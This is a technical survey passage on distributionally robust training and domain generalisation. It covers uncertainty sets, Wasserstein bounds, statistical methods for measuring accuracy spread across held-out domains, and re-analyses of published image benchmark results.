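The spread that robust training reduces also depends on the type of uncertainty set. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2020), in *Worst-Case Sensitivity*, compare sets by how quickly the worst-case loss rises as the set starts to grow around the training sample. If V(ε) is the worst-case loss in a set of size ε and m is the average training loss, the worst-case sensitivity is

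$$S=\lim_{\varepsilon\downarrow 0}\frac{V(\varepsilon)-m}{g(\varepsilon)} .$$

For a small set, the worst-case loss is approximately m + g(ε)S, where g(ε) is √ε for smooth reweighting sets, such as KL and chi-squared balls, and ε for the other sets studied. Robust training therefore penalises S. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2025) gives formulas for several sets.

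| Uncertainty set | What it penalises when small |
|---|---|
| KL, chi-squared and other smooth reweighting | Standard deviation of the training losses, times a constant |
| Total variation, on the sampled points only | Half the gap between the highest and lowest training losses |
| Reweighting with a cap on each weight | Average training loss minus the lowest |
| Mixture of the sample and its worst cases | Average of the worst losses minus the overall average |
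| Order-1 Wasserstein ball | Steepest rise in loss per unit of distance from any training point |

The first four measure spread over examples. Gotoh and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the sensitivity of a reweighting set is zero only if every training point has the same loss. The proof does not cover Wasserstein balls, which allow points to move to places where the sample has none. A model can have equal losses at all training points and still be very sensitive to small shifts in those points.

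For example, suppose the training data consist of four equally common kinds of point. Model A has a loss of 1 on every kind, but its loss rises by 5 per unit of distance in the worst direction. Model B has losses of 0, 0, 0 and 4, and its loss rises by only 1 per unit. (This is possible if the fourth kind is at least 4 units away from the others.)

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average training loss | 1 | 1 |
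| Standard deviation of training losses | 0 | 1.73 |
| Steepest rise per unit of distance | 5 | 1 |
| Loss where the fourth kind makes up half the data | 1 | 2 |
| Loss where every point moves 0.2 in the worst direction | 2 | 1.2 |

A small chi-squared ball favours model A, which performs more evenly across hospitals that differ in their mix of patients. A small order-1 Wasserstein ball favours model B, which performs more evenly across hospitals whose instruments give different readings.

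Different uncertainty sets can even move the solution in opposite directions. In an inventory problem that Gotoh and colleagues simulate, demand comes from a distribution with a mean of 10 in nine cases out of ten, and from one with a mean of 100 in the tenth. The ordinary solution orders 24 units. A chi-squared set raises the order to 44 to limit the losses from rare high demand. A set with capped weights lowers it to 18, which makes the largest losses worse, so this order is less robust than the ordinary one by the chi-squared measure. An order-1 Wasserstein ball leaves the order at 24 over a wide range of radii, as in the earlier ordering problems.

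None of these sets directly penalises the variance of the loss across domains. If the training data pool several domains, the variance over all examples is the average variance within domains plus the variance between the domains' average losses. The second part is often small. Suppose three equally large hospitals have average losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and losses within each hospital have a standard deviation of 0.5. The variance within hospitals is 0.25 and the variance between them is about 0.007, less than 3% of the total. If training reduced the variance within hospitals to 0.205, it could double the standard deviation between hospitals and still cut the total variance by about a tenth. Directly penalising differences between domains requires a different objective and training data that identify each example's domain.

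Robust training may not make solutions vary less from one training sample to another. Gotoh and colleagues (2020) note that robust solutions can vary more than ordinary ones or less, depending on the problem.

### Domains as points in a Wasserstein space

The 2Lr argument uses every domain's distance from the training sample. In *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) use the same step but measure distance from a different centre. They treat each domain as a point in a space of distributions, with the order-2 Wasserstein distance between points. They model the source domains as random draws from a population of domains, much as training examples are random draws from one distribution. Their theorem bounds how much the average loss over that population can exceed the average training loss.

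The theory assumes covariate shift. It also assumes that the expected losses in two domains differ by at most the order-1 Wasserstein distance between them, which means setting L = 1. The centre is the mean domain, a mixture of all the domains in the population. By the triangle inequality, the expected losses in two domains differ by at most the sum of their distances from the mean domain.

Two numbers limit those distances. The first, C, measures how strongly a domain can concentrate where the mean domain is thin. For each domain, one squares the ratio of its density to the mean domain's density and averages the result over the mean domain. C is the largest such average. It equals 1 if all domains are identical and 4 if there are four equally common domains that don't overlap. The second number, K, is a lower limit on the curvature of the representation space, the space in which the network's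 encoder places the images. On a sphere, K is larger when the radius is smaller. Wang, Bai and colleagues show that no domain is farther than √(2(C − 1)/K) from the mean domain, so

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{D}[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_{D'}[\ell]\big|\le 2\sqrt{\frac{2(C-1)}{K}}$$

for any two domains D and D′. This is the 2Lr bound with L = 1 and r = √(2(C − 1)/K), so the standard deviation across domains is at most √(2(C − 1)/K). The published theorem uses the inequality only as a step towards its limit on the average. Two new domains with losses of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same average as two with losses of 0.5, so a limit on the average does not ensure even performance.

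Replacing one of m source domains can change their average loss by at most 1/m of the right-hand side. A standard concentration inequality then gives an error term of

$$2\sqrt{\frac{(C-1)\,\ln(2/\delta)}{mK}},$$

where δ is the accepted chance of failure. More source domains reduce this term, while more images from the same domains do not. The numbers are discouraging, however. With C = 1.5, K = 1 and δ = 0.05, the term is about 1.6 for three source domains, although the loss in this theory can't exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 740 source domains.

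The curvature condition also rules out widely separated domains. If photographs and sketches occupy two regions of the representation space with nothing in between, the condition fails because gradually moving one domain into the other moves probability mass through a region where the mean domain has none. The theory therefore applies best when the encoder has already removed most of the difference between domains. A smaller sphere helps only if the classifier does not become steeper to compensate, because the theory fixes L at 1.

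Wang, Bai and colleagues tested the predictions with ordinary training on PACS, on Office-Home (four styles of pictures of everyday objects) and on four digit collections. They placed the representations on several small spheres and varied the radius. In most cases, higher curvature went with a smaller gap between the error in the unseen domain and the average training error in the sources. Adding source domains usually reduced the gap too. The exception in both experiments was photographs in PACS, whose gap was small at every curvature and fluctuated as the number of sources changed.

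A smaller gap is weaker evidence than a lower error in the unseen domain, because the gap also shrinks if the training error rises. That could happen here, since Wang, Bai and colleagues found that a single small sphere made training difficult by packing the data points too closely together. They therefore used several spheres with separate centres.

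## Measuring spread on held-out domains

Theory cannot determine whether robust training makes performance more even across domains, so the spread must be measured on domains not used in training. A fair comparison with ordinary training could follow these steps.

1. Choose the held-out domains before training anything. If there are only a few domains, hold out each in turn and train on the rest.
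2. Give both methods the same tuning budget and the same selection rule, based on source data only.
3. Train each method several times, using the same seeds for both. (A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the initial weights.)
4. Average the scores over seeds within each held-out domain before computing anything across domains.
5. Report the mean, the standard deviation across domains, the range and the worst-domain score together, and publish the score for every domain and seed.

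The choice of held-out domains can determine which method performs best. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) describes tests on MNIST digits with ten levels of added noise. Some methods did better than ordinary training under heavy noise but much worse at other levels. The held-out domains should therefore include mild and strong versions of the expected shift. A researcher who picks the strength after seeing the results can favour either method.

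A method may also win only because its hyperparameter search was lucky. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each method and repeated the whole study three times, with new settings, initial weights and data splits.

### Five domains, three models

The following accuracies are invented.

| Model | A | B | C | D | E | Mean | Standard deviation | Range | Worst domain |
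|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90 | 85 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 77.0 | 10.8 | 30 | 60 |
| Robust training | 86 | 83 | 79 | 73 | 67 | 77.6 | 6.9 | 19 | 67 |
| Third model | 66 | 66 | 65 | 65 | 64 | 65.2 | 0.7 | 2 | 64 |

For ordinary training, the squared deviations from the mean are 169, 64, 9, 49 and 289. Their average is 116, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 10.8. This population formula divides by the number of domains and describes only these five. Dividing by four instead estimates the spread in a larger population of domains, and gives 12.0 for ordinary training and 7.7 for robust training. The choice matters with so few domains, so a paper should state which formula it uses.

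The robust model has a better mean and a better worst domain than the ordinary model here, but it scores 4 points lower in domain A, so the ordinary model is still the better choice for a hospital that resembles A. The third model has by far the smallest spread, but it is worse than the ordinary model in four of the five domains and worse than the robust model in all five.

*DGSAM* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares about 20 training methods on five image benchmarks. One of them, invariant risk minimisation, looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every source domain. Its standard deviation across domains averages 10.6 points, against 11.4 for ordinary training, but its mean accuracy is also lower, 61.6% against 63.8%. The whole reduction in spread comes from one benchmark, DomainNet, where the standard deviation falls from 19.1 to 15.2 and the mean falls from 42.3%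 to 33.9%. Song and colleagues argue for reporting the mean and the spread together.

### Removing sampling noise

Each domain's score comes from a limited number of test cases. With 500 cases and an accuracy near 77%, the standard error is √(0.77 × 0.23 / 500), or about 1.9 points. Even a model that is equally accurate on every domain will therefore show some spread in its measured scores.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, work out how much this noise adds. They study differences between social groups, but the same mathematics applies to domains. If σ_k is the standard error of the score in domain k, and there are K domains, then on average

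$$\text{observed variance}=\text{true variance}+\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^2 .$$

This holds for variances computed with a denominator of K − 1. With the population formula, which divides by K, the noise term is multiplied by (K − 1)/K, which is 0.8 for five domains.

For ordinary training in the example, the average sampling variance is 3.3, so the corrected variance is 116 − 0.8 × 3.3 = 113.4 and the standard deviation falls from 10.8 to 10.6. For robust training, it falls from 6.9 to 6.7. With 50 test cases per domain, the corrected standard deviations would be 9.5 and 4.5. Noise adds about the same variance to both methods, so it makes up a larger share of the robust method's smaller variance. Small test sets therefore make a robust method's advantage in evenness look smaller than it is.

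The third model has an observed variance of 0.56, less than the 3.6 that noise alone would produce on average, so its corrected variance is negative and is conventionally set to zero. The model's accuracy may still vary between domains. *A Re-Analysis of the Cochrane Library Data*, which examines variation between medical studies, warns that an estimate of zero probably hides real variation when there are few studies.

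Noise also inflates the range, as Lum and colleagues found in simulations, though no equally simple correction exists. Noise tends to push the lowest of several scores below the true accuracy in the worst domain.

If each domain has its own training runs, differences between runs add another noise term, equal to the variance over seeds within a domain divided by the number of seeds. More seeds reduce this term but not the noise from a small test set, which only more test cases can reduce. For clinical prediction models, *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* cites a minimum of 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it. For a rare disease, many single hospitals would have fewer than 100 patients with the outcome.

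### Why the plus-or-minus figure is not the spread

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report an accuracy of 85.7 ± 0.5 for ordinary training on PACS. The 85.7 is an average over the four styles, and the 0.5 is the standard error of that average over three repetitions. Accuracy is 97.8% on photographs, 88.1% on art, 79.1% on sketches and 78.0% on cartoons. The standard deviation across these styles is 8.0 points, 16 times the standard error. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of shifts between real hospitals, cameras and countries, also reports variation over repeated runs, in its case as standard deviations.

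Standard deviations over random seeds help to judge whether a difference in average accuracy could be due to chance. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), for example, the best specialised method beats ordinary training by 2.0 points, and the standard deviations over three seeds are 1.3 and 1.6. These standard deviations don't measure whether a model does much worse on one domain than on another.

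*Attention Drift Regularization with Adaptive Initialization for Domain-Robust Visual Recognition* (2026) reports that adding a penalty to group DRO cut its standard deviation over three seeds from 1.79 to 0.15 on VLCS, a benchmark of four photo collections. The paper fairly describes this as greater reliability across random initialisations, but the accuracies on the four collections could be as far apart as before. Three seeds also give only a rough estimate of seed variation. If two methods have normally distributed scores with equal variance and each is run three times, one measured standard deviation will be at least twice the other about 40% of the time.

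Readers cannot calculate how much the average accuracy across domains varies over seeds from the standard deviation in each domain alone. Suppose the accuracy in each of two domains has a standard deviation of 2 points over seeds. The standard deviation of their average is 2 points if the two scores rise and fall together by the same amount, about 1.4 if they are independent, and 0 if one always rises as much as the other falls. *From Relevance to Validity* (2026), which holds out each of 49 groups of software tools in turn, makes the same point and does not compute the overall standard deviation without the score for each domain and seed.

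### How little three or four domains reveal

A benchmark with four domains gives only four observations of how domains differ, however many images it contains. Assuming that the domains are a random sample from a population in which accuracy is normally distributed, the table gives the 95% confidence interval for the population's standard deviation as a multiple of the sample standard deviation (calculated by dividing by K − 1, where K is the number of domains).

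| Number of domains | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 1.5 |
| 49 | 0.83 | 1.2 |

In the five-domain example, the interval runs from about 7 to 35 points for ordinary training and from 5 to 22 for robust training. Benchmark domains are also not random samples, since researchers chose photographs, art, cartoons and sketches because they look different. Splitting the sketches into ten batches would not help, because the batches would share the same style.

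When no other domains are available, a single dataset can still provide some evidence. In *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021) estimate the average loss in the worst subpopulation of a chosen size. The user specifies what may change, such as how often doctors order a test, and what must stay fixed, such as the mix of patients. The method can only reweight situations that the data contain so, as they note, records from an emergency department cannot show how a model would perform in intensive care.

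### Hard domains

A low score may mean that the domain is hard, not that the model transfers badly. Koh and colleagues give the example of finding wheat heads in photographs of fields. Farmers in some regions plant wheat more densely, which makes the heads harder to tell apart, so even a model trained on photographs from such a region would score lower there.

Koh and colleagues recommend comparing a model's score in a new domain with the score of a model trained on data from that domain. This takes many labelled examples, so they often add some data from the new domain to the usual training set instead. On the wheat dataset, that raised accuracy from 49.6% to 63.3%. The remaining errors occur even without a shift to an unfamiliar region.

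Adjusting for the difficulty of each domain can reverse a conclusion about which model performs more evenly. Suppose that models trained on data from domains A to E would score 94, 92, 90, 80 and 68 on those domains. The ordinary model falls short of these scores by 4, 7, 10, 10 and 8 points, with a standard deviation of 2.2. The robust model falls short by 8, 9, 11, 7 and 1, with a standard deviation of 3.4. Robust training has therefore made the losses due to the shift less even, although it has made accuracy more even. A patient in domain E cares about accuracy, but a researcher studying how well a method handles shift also needs the shortfalls.

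### When accuracy and loss disagree

The Wasserstein guarantee applies to loss, not accuracy, and either can be even across domains when the other is not. For example, suppose a two-class model is right on 80% of cases in each of two domains and gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 whenever it is right. When it is wrong, it gives the correct label a probability of 0.4 in the first domain and 0.01 in the second. Its accuracy is the same in both domains, but its average logarithmic loss is 0.27 in the first and 1.01 in the second.

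Domains can differ greatly in accuracy but little in loss when predictions are near the decision threshold. If the correct label always gets a probability of 0.51 in one domain and 0.49 in another, the losses are 0.67 and 0.71, but the accuracies are 100% and 0%.

A method can also reduce the spread in loss across domains without changing any predictions. In a two-class classifier, dividing all the raw scores by a large number before converting them to probabilities pushes every probability towards 0.5 and every loss towards 0.69. The spread in loss almost disappears, while each domain's accuracy stays the same. Robust training can make a model less confident, so a smaller spread in loss may partly reflect this effect. Reporting the spread in both loss and accuracy makes the effect visible.

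### Testing a difference in spread

The standard deviations of 10.8 and 6.9 come from the same five domains, so a test should compare the methods in pairs. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) explains the benefit of pairing runs by seed with the formula

$$\operatorname{Var}(X-Y)=\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Y)-2\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y).$$

If two methods' scores each have a standard deviation of 2 and their correlation is 0.8, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 1.3 with pairing and 2.8 without it. Pairing by domain reduces the standard deviation in the same way, because a hard domain tends to lower both scores.

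For a difference in spread, the bootstrap works as follows.

1. Draw as many domains as there are in the study, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw seeds with replacement. If every run covers all the held-out domains, draw one set of seeds for the whole table. If each domain has its own runs, draw seeds separately for each domain drawn.
3. Use the same draws for both methods, and average each method's scores over the drawn seeds within each domain.
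4. Compute each method's standard deviation across the drawn domains, and divide the robust figure by the ordinary one.
5. Repeat thousands of times. The middle 95% of the ratios form the confidence interval, and an interval entirely below 1 is evidence that robust training narrows the spread.

The ratio is better than the difference here because resampling repeats some domains, which reduces the variance by a fifth on average when there are five domains. Taking a ratio largely cancels this reduction. Resampling also adds a second layer of noise. Lum and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals for the variance missed the true value far too often, even with the noise correction, until they corrected for both layers of noise.

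Resampling only the domains or only the runs can make weak evidence look strong. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) compares two ways of reducing gender bias in a language model, using 25 training runs and 60 occupations. The p-value, which measures how easily chance could explain the result, is 0.005 when resampling only the runs, 0.053 when resampling only the occupations, and 0.132 when resampling both.

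Treating every combination of domain and seed as a separate observation can understate the uncertainty of the average. Suppose four domains differ with a standard deviation of 8 points, and four seeds barely differ. The standard error of the mean over domains is 8/√4 = 4 points, but counting 16 independent scores would give 2. Owen (2007) shows in *The pigeonhole bootstrap* that resampling rows and columns (here, domains and seeds) separately avoids this error and slightly overstates the uncertainty of an average. That result is for large tables, and no bootstrap is exact for data of this kind.

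With five domains, the bootstrap can greatly understate uncertainty because it can only resample those five. In the example, performance on any two domains is closer under robust training than under ordinary training. The robust standard deviation is therefore smaller in every possible bootstrap sample except the 5 out of 3,125 that contain a single domain five times.

A sign-flip test is more cautious. Gupta and Sethi (2026), in *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature-Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization*, use one for average accuracy, after averaging four seeds within each held-out domain. To adapt it to spread, take each domain's squared deviation from the method's own mean, and subtract the robust value from the ordinary one. The results for A to E are 98, 35, 7, 28 and 177, and their average is 69, the difference between the two variances. If the methods were equally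 uneven, each of these numbers would be about as likely to be negative as positive. (The test is approximate, because the means are themselves estimates.)

Five domains allow 32 ways to assign the signs, and only the all-plus and all-minus assignments give an average as far from zero as the observed one. The two-sided p-value is therefore 2/32, or 0.0625, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05 even though all five domains have the same sign. The smallest possible p-value is 0.125 with four domains, as Gupta and Sethi note for their own test, and 0.031 with six. Adding seeds cannot lower these minimums, which depend only on the number of domains.

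## Results on image domains

The standard deviations and ranges across domains in the tables and text below are our own calculations from published scores, using the population formula.

### Digits

Volpi and colleagues tested their augmentation algorithm in the digit experiment described at the start. They tried 11 values of γ, from 0.000001 to 10,000, with one to four rounds of augmentation. The results are averages over ten runs according to the paper's text, but twenty according to the caption of the detailed table. The accuracies below, in percent, are for γ = 1.

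| Training | SVHN | SYN | MNIST-M | USPS | Mean | Standard deviation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.3 | 40.6 | 54.8 | 78.9 | 50.7 | 18.8 | 50.6 |
| One round | 28.4 | 41.8 | 55.7 | 77.8 | 50.9 | 18.3 | 49.4 |
| Two rounds | 30.6 | 43.1 | 57.9 | 77.2 | 52.2 | 17.4 | 46.6 |
| Three rounds | 31.4 | 42.6 | 57.1 | 77.4 | 52.1 | 17.2 | 46.0 |
| Four rounds | 33.5 | 44.1 | 58.4 | 76.8 | 53.2 | 16.2 | 43.3 |

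Accuracy rises on the three datasets that look least like MNIST and falls on USPS, the most similar one, so the robust network is worse for someone who only needs to read scanned mail. The gains and the loss both narrow the spread. If accuracy on USPS had stayed at 78.9%, the standard deviation after four rounds would be 17.0, so the loss on USPS accounts for about 30% of the drop from 18.8 to 16.2.

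The range narrows in all 44 combinations of γ and number of rounds, because average accuracy on SVHN is higher than with ordinary training and average accuracy on USPS is lower. These results share one baseline, so they are not 44 independent confirmations.

Volpi and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy on USPS to its similarity to MNIST. Their algorithm optimises for the worst case, so it does not explore the region where USPS lies. Because the min-max objective depends only on the largest loss, training can reduce accuracy on an easy domain without increasing the objective.

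On the three distant collections, the algorithm also beat dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Its gains added to those of ridge regularisation, which penalises large weights. ADDA, a domain adaptation method, did clearly better than the algorithm on USPS and slightly better on MNIST-M, but it did worse on SYN and did not converge on SVHN.

Another experiment compared distance in pixels with distance in features, using one round and γ = 10,000. The feature version did better on the unseen collections, but this may be because the pixel version barely changed the images. With this γ, moving an image by a pixel distance of only 0.1 adds a penalty of 50, far more than the loss is likely to rise. The feature version can still change pixels a lot where doing so barely changes the features. A fair test would match the radii or tune γ separately for each distance.

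The confidence-based ensemble used seven networks, with γ from 1 down to 0.000001. Volpi and colleagues compared it with an ensemble of the same size, trained in the ordinary way from different initial weights. The robust ensemble was more accurate than single robust networks on several datasets and improved with more rounds. It did not improve on USPS, the nearest domain, so choosing among radii by confidence did not recover the accuracy lost there.

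### Street scenes

The second experiment in the paper used SYNTHIA, a set of computer-generated driving scenes. A network learned to label every pixel in an image by training on 900 images of one location under one condition, such as a highway in fog. The tests covered two other locations under five conditions each. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over the classes and given as a percentage. The robust networks used one round of augmentation and γ = 1. In each cell, the first number is for ordinary training and the second for robust training.

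| Training images | Mean over ten tests | Standard deviation | Worst test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, dawn | 16.3 → 22.4 | 3.4 → 3.4 | 10.7 → 17.0 |
| Highway, fog | 15.0 → 19.7 | 5.1 → 4.9 | 9.0 → 11.0 |
| Highway, night | 13.1 → 21.8 | 3.2 → 3.7 | 7.7 → 14.5 |
| Highway, spring | 16.0 → 23.3 | 2.8 → 4.0 | 10.8 → 14.6 |
| Highway, winter | 15.9 → 19.4 | 2.3 → 4.2 | 11.7 → 12.5 |
| New York, dawn | 19.3 → 23.1 | 4.0 → 3.6 | 13.1 → 17.8 |
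| New York, fog | 16.6 → 19.9 | 5.6 → 3.5 | 9.1 → 15.4 |
| New York, night | 18.7 → 22.2 | 4.8 → 3.1 | 13.1 → 17.3 |
| New York, spring | 20.2 → 17.9 | 4.9 → 4.7 | 12.8 → 11.2 |

Robust training on highway images improved the score in all 50 tests, but the standard deviation rose clearly for three of the five training conditions. With spring images, for example, the gains ranged from 3.4 to 10.7 points, and the larger gains were often on tests that were not among the hardest. Robust training on New York spring images slightly reduced the standard deviation but worsened the score in nine of the ten tests. Ranking the methods by spread alone would favor ordinary training in the first case and robust training in the second.

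The mean rose most for highway images taken at night. Volpi and colleagues suggest that ordinary training on such images biases a network toward dark scenes, and that training on worst-case images overcomes this bias.

### Close in features, far in inputs

The feature penalty limits how different the generated images can be from the source. In *Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization*, Qiao, Zhao and Peng (2020) add a reward for images that look unlike the source. Their method, M-ADA, measures this difference with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on the source reconstructs unfamiliar images badly, so a larger error indicates a greater difference from the source.

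1. Train the autoencoder V on the source images.
2. Generate a new domain by changing each image x into an image x⁺ through gradient ascent on

$$\ell(\theta;(x^+,y))-\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert g(x^+)-g(x)\rVert^2+\beta\lVert x^+-V(x^+)\rVert^2 .$$

3. Retrain the autoencoder on the new domain.
4. Take a trial descent step on the source images and measure the loss of the resulting weights on every generated domain.
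5. Update the original weights using the gradient of the source loss plus these losses.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there are three generated domains.

The second term in the formula keeps the image's features close to the original's, and the third pushes the image away from the source. The uncertainty set therefore contains domains within a distance ρ of the source in features and at least η away in inputs. This excludes the source itself, but the source loss in step 5 keeps it in training.

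Qiao and colleagues repeated the digit experiment with their own baseline and their own runs of the earlier augmentation algorithm.

| Training | SVHN | SYN | MNIST-M | USPS | Mean | Standard deviation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.8 | 39.7 | 52.7 | 76.9 | 49.3 | 18.2 | 49.1 |
| Earlier augmentation | 35.5 | 45.3 | 60.4 | 77.3 | 54.6 | 15.8 | 41.8 |
| M-ADA without the push | 37.3 | 45.6 | 61.4 | 77.4 | 55.4 | 15.3 | 40.0 |
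| M-ADA without the feature penalty | 41.4 | 47.9 | 67.3 | 78.2 | 58.7 | 14.8 | 36.9 |
| Full M-ADA | 42.6 | 49.0 | 67.9 | 78.5 | 59.5 | 14.4 | 36.0 |

M-ADA narrows the spread without reducing accuracy on any dataset. Accuracy rises by almost 15 points on SVHN and by 1.6 on USPS. The earlier algorithm does not lose accuracy on USPS in these runs either, so the loss that Volpi and colleagues found may depend on details of training. A single M-ADA network is also more accurate on average than the earlier ensemble of seven networks, which averages 55.8%, and it takes 3.1 milliseconds per image, compared with 22.1 for the ensemble.

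A method can raise the mean and also increase the spread. Another method in the comparison, d-SNE, pulls images of the same digit together in feature space. It raises the mean to 52.1% by reaching 93.2% on USPS, but its accuracy on SVHN drops to 26.2% and the standard deviation grows to 25.3.

Qiao and colleagues chose the number of generated domains and the weight β by "the best classification accuracy" and do not describe a separate validation set. If they measured that accuracy on the unseen collections, the comparison is biased towards M-ADA.

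A harder test used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The networks trained on clean photographs and were then tested on versions with 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and noise. The results below, in percent, are for the highest severity and treat each corruption as a domain.

| Training | Mean | Standard deviation | Range | Worst corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.1 | 19.6 | 65.6 | 25.7 (impulse noise) |
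| Earlier augmentation | 58.3 | 19.5 | 67.7 | 22.3 (impulse noise) |
| M-ADA | 65.6 | 15.1 | 61.1 | 29.7 (reduced contrast) |

The earlier algorithm raises the mean by about two points, but the spread hardly changes and the worst score falls. M-ADA narrows the spread mainly by improving accuracy on noisy images. With shot noise, for example, accuracy rises from 35.4% to 60.6%. But on images with reduced contrast it falls from 36.9% to 29.7%, so accuracy in one domain can drop sharply even when the worst-domain score improves.

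Qiao and colleagues also report that M-ADA greatly reduces the standard deviations in their results for each severity level. At the highest severity, the ± figure is 1.2 for M-ADA, 2.5 for the earlier algorithm and 0.8 for ordinary training. These figures are too small to be the spread between corruptions. If they measure variation between runs, ordinary training is the most stable of the three at this severity.

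On the street scenes, M-ADA raised the mean by 3.6, 1.8 and 2.5 points for highway images taken at dawn, in fog and in spring. The standard deviation changed little, from 16.3 to 15.9, from 13.7 to 14.5 and from 12.3 to 11.7. The earlier algorithm gained only 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8 points in these comparisons, whereas Volpi and colleagues had reported gains of 6.1, 4.7 and 7.3. Much of the original gain may have come from comparison with a weak baseline, since ordinary training with spring images scored 16.0 in the original study and 35.0 in the later one.

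Peng, Qiao and Zhao (2021) follow up in *Out-of-Domain Generalization from a Single Source* by perturbing hidden features and labels together and estimating the uncertainty of the generated domains.

### A Wasserstein component in a pretrained model

CLIP, a model trained on a very large number of captioned images, can recognise objects in many styles without further training. In *Prompt Disentanglement via Language Guidance and Representation Alignment for Domain Generalization*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2025) keep CLIP's weights fixed and train only prompts, short sequences of numbers added to the model's inputs. One component of their method, Worst Explicit Representation Alignment (WERA), is based on the worst case in a Wasserstein ball.

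WERA changes an image's style inside the network. After the first layer, it replaces the mean and standard deviation of each feature channel with a mixture of the values from this image and others in the same batch. It adjusts the mixing weights over ten ascent steps to increase the classification loss minus 8 times the squared distance between the original and restyled features. It then trains the prompts on both versions, weighting the original loss by 0.6 and the restyled loss by 0.4.

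The search covers only mixtures of styles already in the batch, which are a small part of a Wasserstein ball. So the guarantee Cheng and colleagues prove for the whole ball does not apply to the trained model.

The experiments used PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, DomainNet and TerraIncognita, which contains wildlife photographs from cameras at four locations. Each domain served in turn as the unseen one, and the results are averages of three runs. The results in the table isolate the effect of WERA by holding the text-guided components constant.

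| Benchmark | Without WERA | Fixed style mixing | WERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 97.1 | 97.2 | 97.6 |
| VLCS | 85.7 | 85.9 | 86.3 |
| Office-Home | 86.1 | 86.2 | 86.8 |
| TerraIncognita | 56.8 | 57.1 | 58.4 |
| DomainNet | 61.8 | 62.0 | 62.5 |
| Average | 77.5 | 77.7 | 78.3 |

WERA raises the average by 0.77 points. Mixing styles with fixed weights accounts for 0.17 of this, and searching for harmful mixtures adds the other 0.60. Without the text component that a language model helps to write, WERA's gain is almost the same, at 0.80. Cheng and colleagues quote much larger improvements for WERA, such as 10.2 points on TerraIncognita, but those also include the effect of the component that uses text to guide the visual prompts.

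The gain is largest on TerraIncognita, the benchmark with the lowest accuracy. Each score in the table is an average over four to six domains, so this pattern does not show that WERA makes accuracy more even across domains. The significance tests compare only training runs. The paper's single-source experiments use only the text component, so they provide no evidence about WERA.

### Plain Wasserstein training under occlusion and noise

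Liu, Jiao and colleagues compared Wasserstein DRO with ordinary training on MNIST without generating a larger dataset or changing the network. They trained on 3,000 images, tested on 600, and repeated each experiment 20 times. They used three distortions: a blank square over part of the digit, a bright patch in the top-left corner, and random noise on every pixel. They also gave some distorted images the label of a similar digit, such as 5 for a 3.

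The distortions affected 10%, 20% or 30% of the training images and twice that share of the distorted test set. The test domain was therefore a stronger version of a shift already present in the training data. Cross-validation chose the radius from 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The table gives accuracy in percent, with ordinary training first and Wasserstein training second.

| Distortion | Share of training images | Clean test set | Distorted test set |
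|---|---|---|---|
| Blank square | 10% | 95.7 → 96.2 | 84.9 → 85.4 |
| Blank square | 20% | 95.4 → 95.8 | 76.9 → 77.3 |
| Blank square | 30% | 94.6 → 95.3 | 68.9 → 69.5 |
| Corner patch | 10% | 95.7 → 96.5 | 89.3 → 90.2 |
| Corner patch | 20% | 95.7 → 96.6 | 83.8 → 85.0 |
| Corner patch | 30% | 95.5 → 96.3 | 78.5 → 79.2 |
| Noise | 10% | 95.8 → 96.7 | 89.2 → 89.9 |
| Noise | 20% | 95.8 → 96.3 | 83.5 → 84.2 |
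| Noise | 30% | 95.4 → 96.1 | 78.1 → 77.8 |

Wasserstein training does better in 17 of the 18 comparisons, but the gains are small. They average 0.7 points on the clean test set, or about four of the 600 images, and 0.6 on the distorted one.

The gap between the two test sets averages 14.1 points with ordinary training and 14.2 with Wasserstein training, and it widens in six of the nine rows. The method therefore raises accuracy without making it more even. The gain is at least as large on clean images, so the penalty probably works by reducing overfitting to a small training set with some wrong labels. Part of the gap also comes from wrong test labels, because a network that correctly reads a 3 labelled as a 5 is marked wrong.

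### How much comes from the ball

In the original digit experiment, the weight on the distance penalty, γ, had little effect on SVHN accuracy. For each γ, we averaged accuracy over the four settings for the number of rounds. The averages lie between 30.2% and 32.9% and show no clear trend, although the highest γ is ten billion times the lowest. When γ was low, the limit of 15 ascent steps may have kept the images from moving far enough for the penalty to matter.

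The number of rounds had a clearer effect. Averaged over γ, accuracy on SVHN rose from 29.6% after one round to 33.1% after four. Each round adds 10,000 images, so the improvement could come from more varied data rather than from the search for the worst case. Volpi and colleagues did not test this by adding the same number of images with random changes of equal size. The test of WERA includes a similar control, fixed style mixing, so its 0.60-point gain is better evidence that searching for the worst case helps.

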